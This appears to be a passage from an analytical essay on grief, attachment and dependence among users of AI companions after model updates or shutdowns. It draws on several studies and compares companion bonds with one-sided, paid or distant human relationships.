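Naito attributes the gap between Japanese and English posts to culture, since Japanese users may think of themselves more in terms of their relationships. This may be true, but the gap could also partly reflect how people post on X in each language, since nearly a third of the English posts were memes, in-jokes and other things that fitted no category, compared with 14% of the Japanese ones. The gap also doesn't show that Japanese users are more dependent, because Naito put dependency and attachment in one category.

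Many people protested for reasons other than attachment. About 13% of the posts in Lai's study concerned reliance on GPT-4o for work and similar tasks. Among posts that gave a reason in Wu's study, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, but 29% mentioned users' rights. There were also far fewer people than posts. The posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study averaged nearly ten posts each.

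Human relationships also end without warning, but a software update can change AI companions for thousands of users on the same day, and the company can restore the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the option to switch back helps by randomly assigning 320 companion users to imagine an update that either made their companion cold or changed nothing. Among those who imagined a cold companion, expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without the option and 39 with it. When the update changed nothing, the option raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

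Hoping to get a companion back can also keep people from moving on. *"Death" of a Chatbot* analysed about 800 posts on companion forums and found that people who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. One user repeatedly loaded saved conversations into a new version, knowing that it would fail again, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". A button that restores the old companion would end such attempts, but a forum rumour that someone has found a way to restore it might start them again.

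### Whether a daily life would make the loss worse

No study has compared losing a companion that has a daily life with losing one that doesn't, but there are reasons to expect the first loss to be worse. *"Death" of a Chatbot* found that people who wrote about their companion as a person, with a name and a pronoun, also tended to describe more intense grief. Details such as a job or a sister make a companion seem more like a particular person, and a user who loses the companion also loses the sister and the rest of the story.

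When a companion has a daily life, users also have more ways to notice that it has changed. In 22% of the forum discussions about AI models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed, users mentioned a companion's personality drifting even though the model version had not changed. Users of a companion without a daily life notice such drift in its tone or humour, while the barista's user would also notice if the companion forgot where it worked.

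On the other hand, a companion's life may be easier to save if it exists as written text. Lai summarises a study by Jaime Banks of the shutdown of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service, while those who saw it as inseparable from the app grieved as they would after a death. Many GPT-4o users also saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui". A user could copy a page about the barista's job, friends and past to another service in a minute, but moving a town full of simulated characters would be much harder.

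The story could also provide an ending. If an app had to close, the barista could take a job abroad and say goodbye. This might spare some users months of attempted repairs, because users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* rarely talked about reversing a change that they saw as the companion's own choice, but often tried to rescue a companion from what a company had done to it. However, the study's summary table also lists repeated repair attempts for losses that users blamed on the companion, so the difference may be smaller than the text suggests. A companion that appears to choose a job over the user could also hurt more than a server failure, and the feelings of rejection among some Replika users may be evidence of this.

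A trial could settle much of this. It would give some people companions with a daily life and others companions without one for two months, tell everyone from the start when the companions would end, and measure distress for several weeks afterwards.

### What grief shows about dependence

Grief after an update is good evidence that some users were attached, but not that their reliance harmed them. A widow may grieve for years without having relied on her husband in a harmful way. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. The risk he sees is that attachment lets a company's decisions hurt them.

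That risk is serious, but the harm in these studies came from losing the companion. If a user was doing well in January and depressed after the update in February, the update hurt them, but this doesn't show that relying on the companion was already hurting them. To tell whether the user was dependent, researchers would need to know what the user's life was like while the companion still worked, and whether they had tried to use it less.

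*"Death" of a Chatbot* quotes two people who illustrate the difference. The user who kept loading saved conversations recognised the harm but couldn't stop, which is close to the definition of dependence. The other, a married father, had role-played as a prince with a female knight to protect him. He noticed that the story was taking up more and more of his time and thoughts, so he deleted the app. He felt "broken" afterwards, but he had been able to leave, a difference that would be missed by counting sad posts.

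How long people protest isn't a good measure of dependence either. The #Keep4o posts continued for almost eight months, but a person can campaign for a model's return because they think a company broke a promise. A better sign would be that users still had trouble calming down or sleeping without the companion months later, even if they had stopped posting about it.

### Human bonds that are one-sided, paid for or distant

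Some human relationships, like those with AI companions, are one-sided, paid for, or separate from the rest of a person's life. A fan may love a singer who has never heard of them, people pay therapists to listen, and a penfriend abroad may know nobody else in the writer's life. We don't usually conclude that people in these relationships are emotionally dependent. So a defender of AI companions can fairly ask why a bond with one should worry us more.

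| Difference from a nearby friend | A human bond that shares it | What is still different about a companion |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't check or join its life | A penfriend abroad | The penfriend has a real home that the writer could visit |
| It doesn't need the user | A singer and a fan | The companion answers the user personally |
| Somebody earns money from the bond | A private therapist | The therapist has professional duties and other appointments |
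| It is there whenever the user wants | A devoted parent | The parent sleeps, falls ill and can refuse |
| It can change or vanish without warning | A partner who walks out | One company can do this to thousands of people at once, and can undo it |

The reply works well against the first difference. A penfriend's stories about work can comfort someone for decades without them ever meeting, so being unable to visit the barista's coffee shop is probably not very dangerous in itself. Payment and one-sidedness don't seem dangerous by themselves either.

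One-sided, paid and long-distance human relationships have limits that an AI companion lacks. A paid therapist is usually available for only an hour a week. A singer doesn't know the fan and doesn't reply to messages at two in the morning. A penfriend's letter may take a fortnight to arrive. An AI companion presented as a barista can be all three kinds of relationship at once and still be available all night.

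Three differences therefore remain after this reply. The companion is always available, listening requires no sacrifice from it, and a company can rewrite it. A developer could remove much of the constant availability by closing the app during the barista's shifts, and could partly address the company's control by letting users keep an old version or take the character elsewhere. The lack of sacrifice is harder to change. A program can make the barista lose patience with a user who calls every night, but the developer or the user can restore that patience by changing a setting, which nobody can do with a tired friend.
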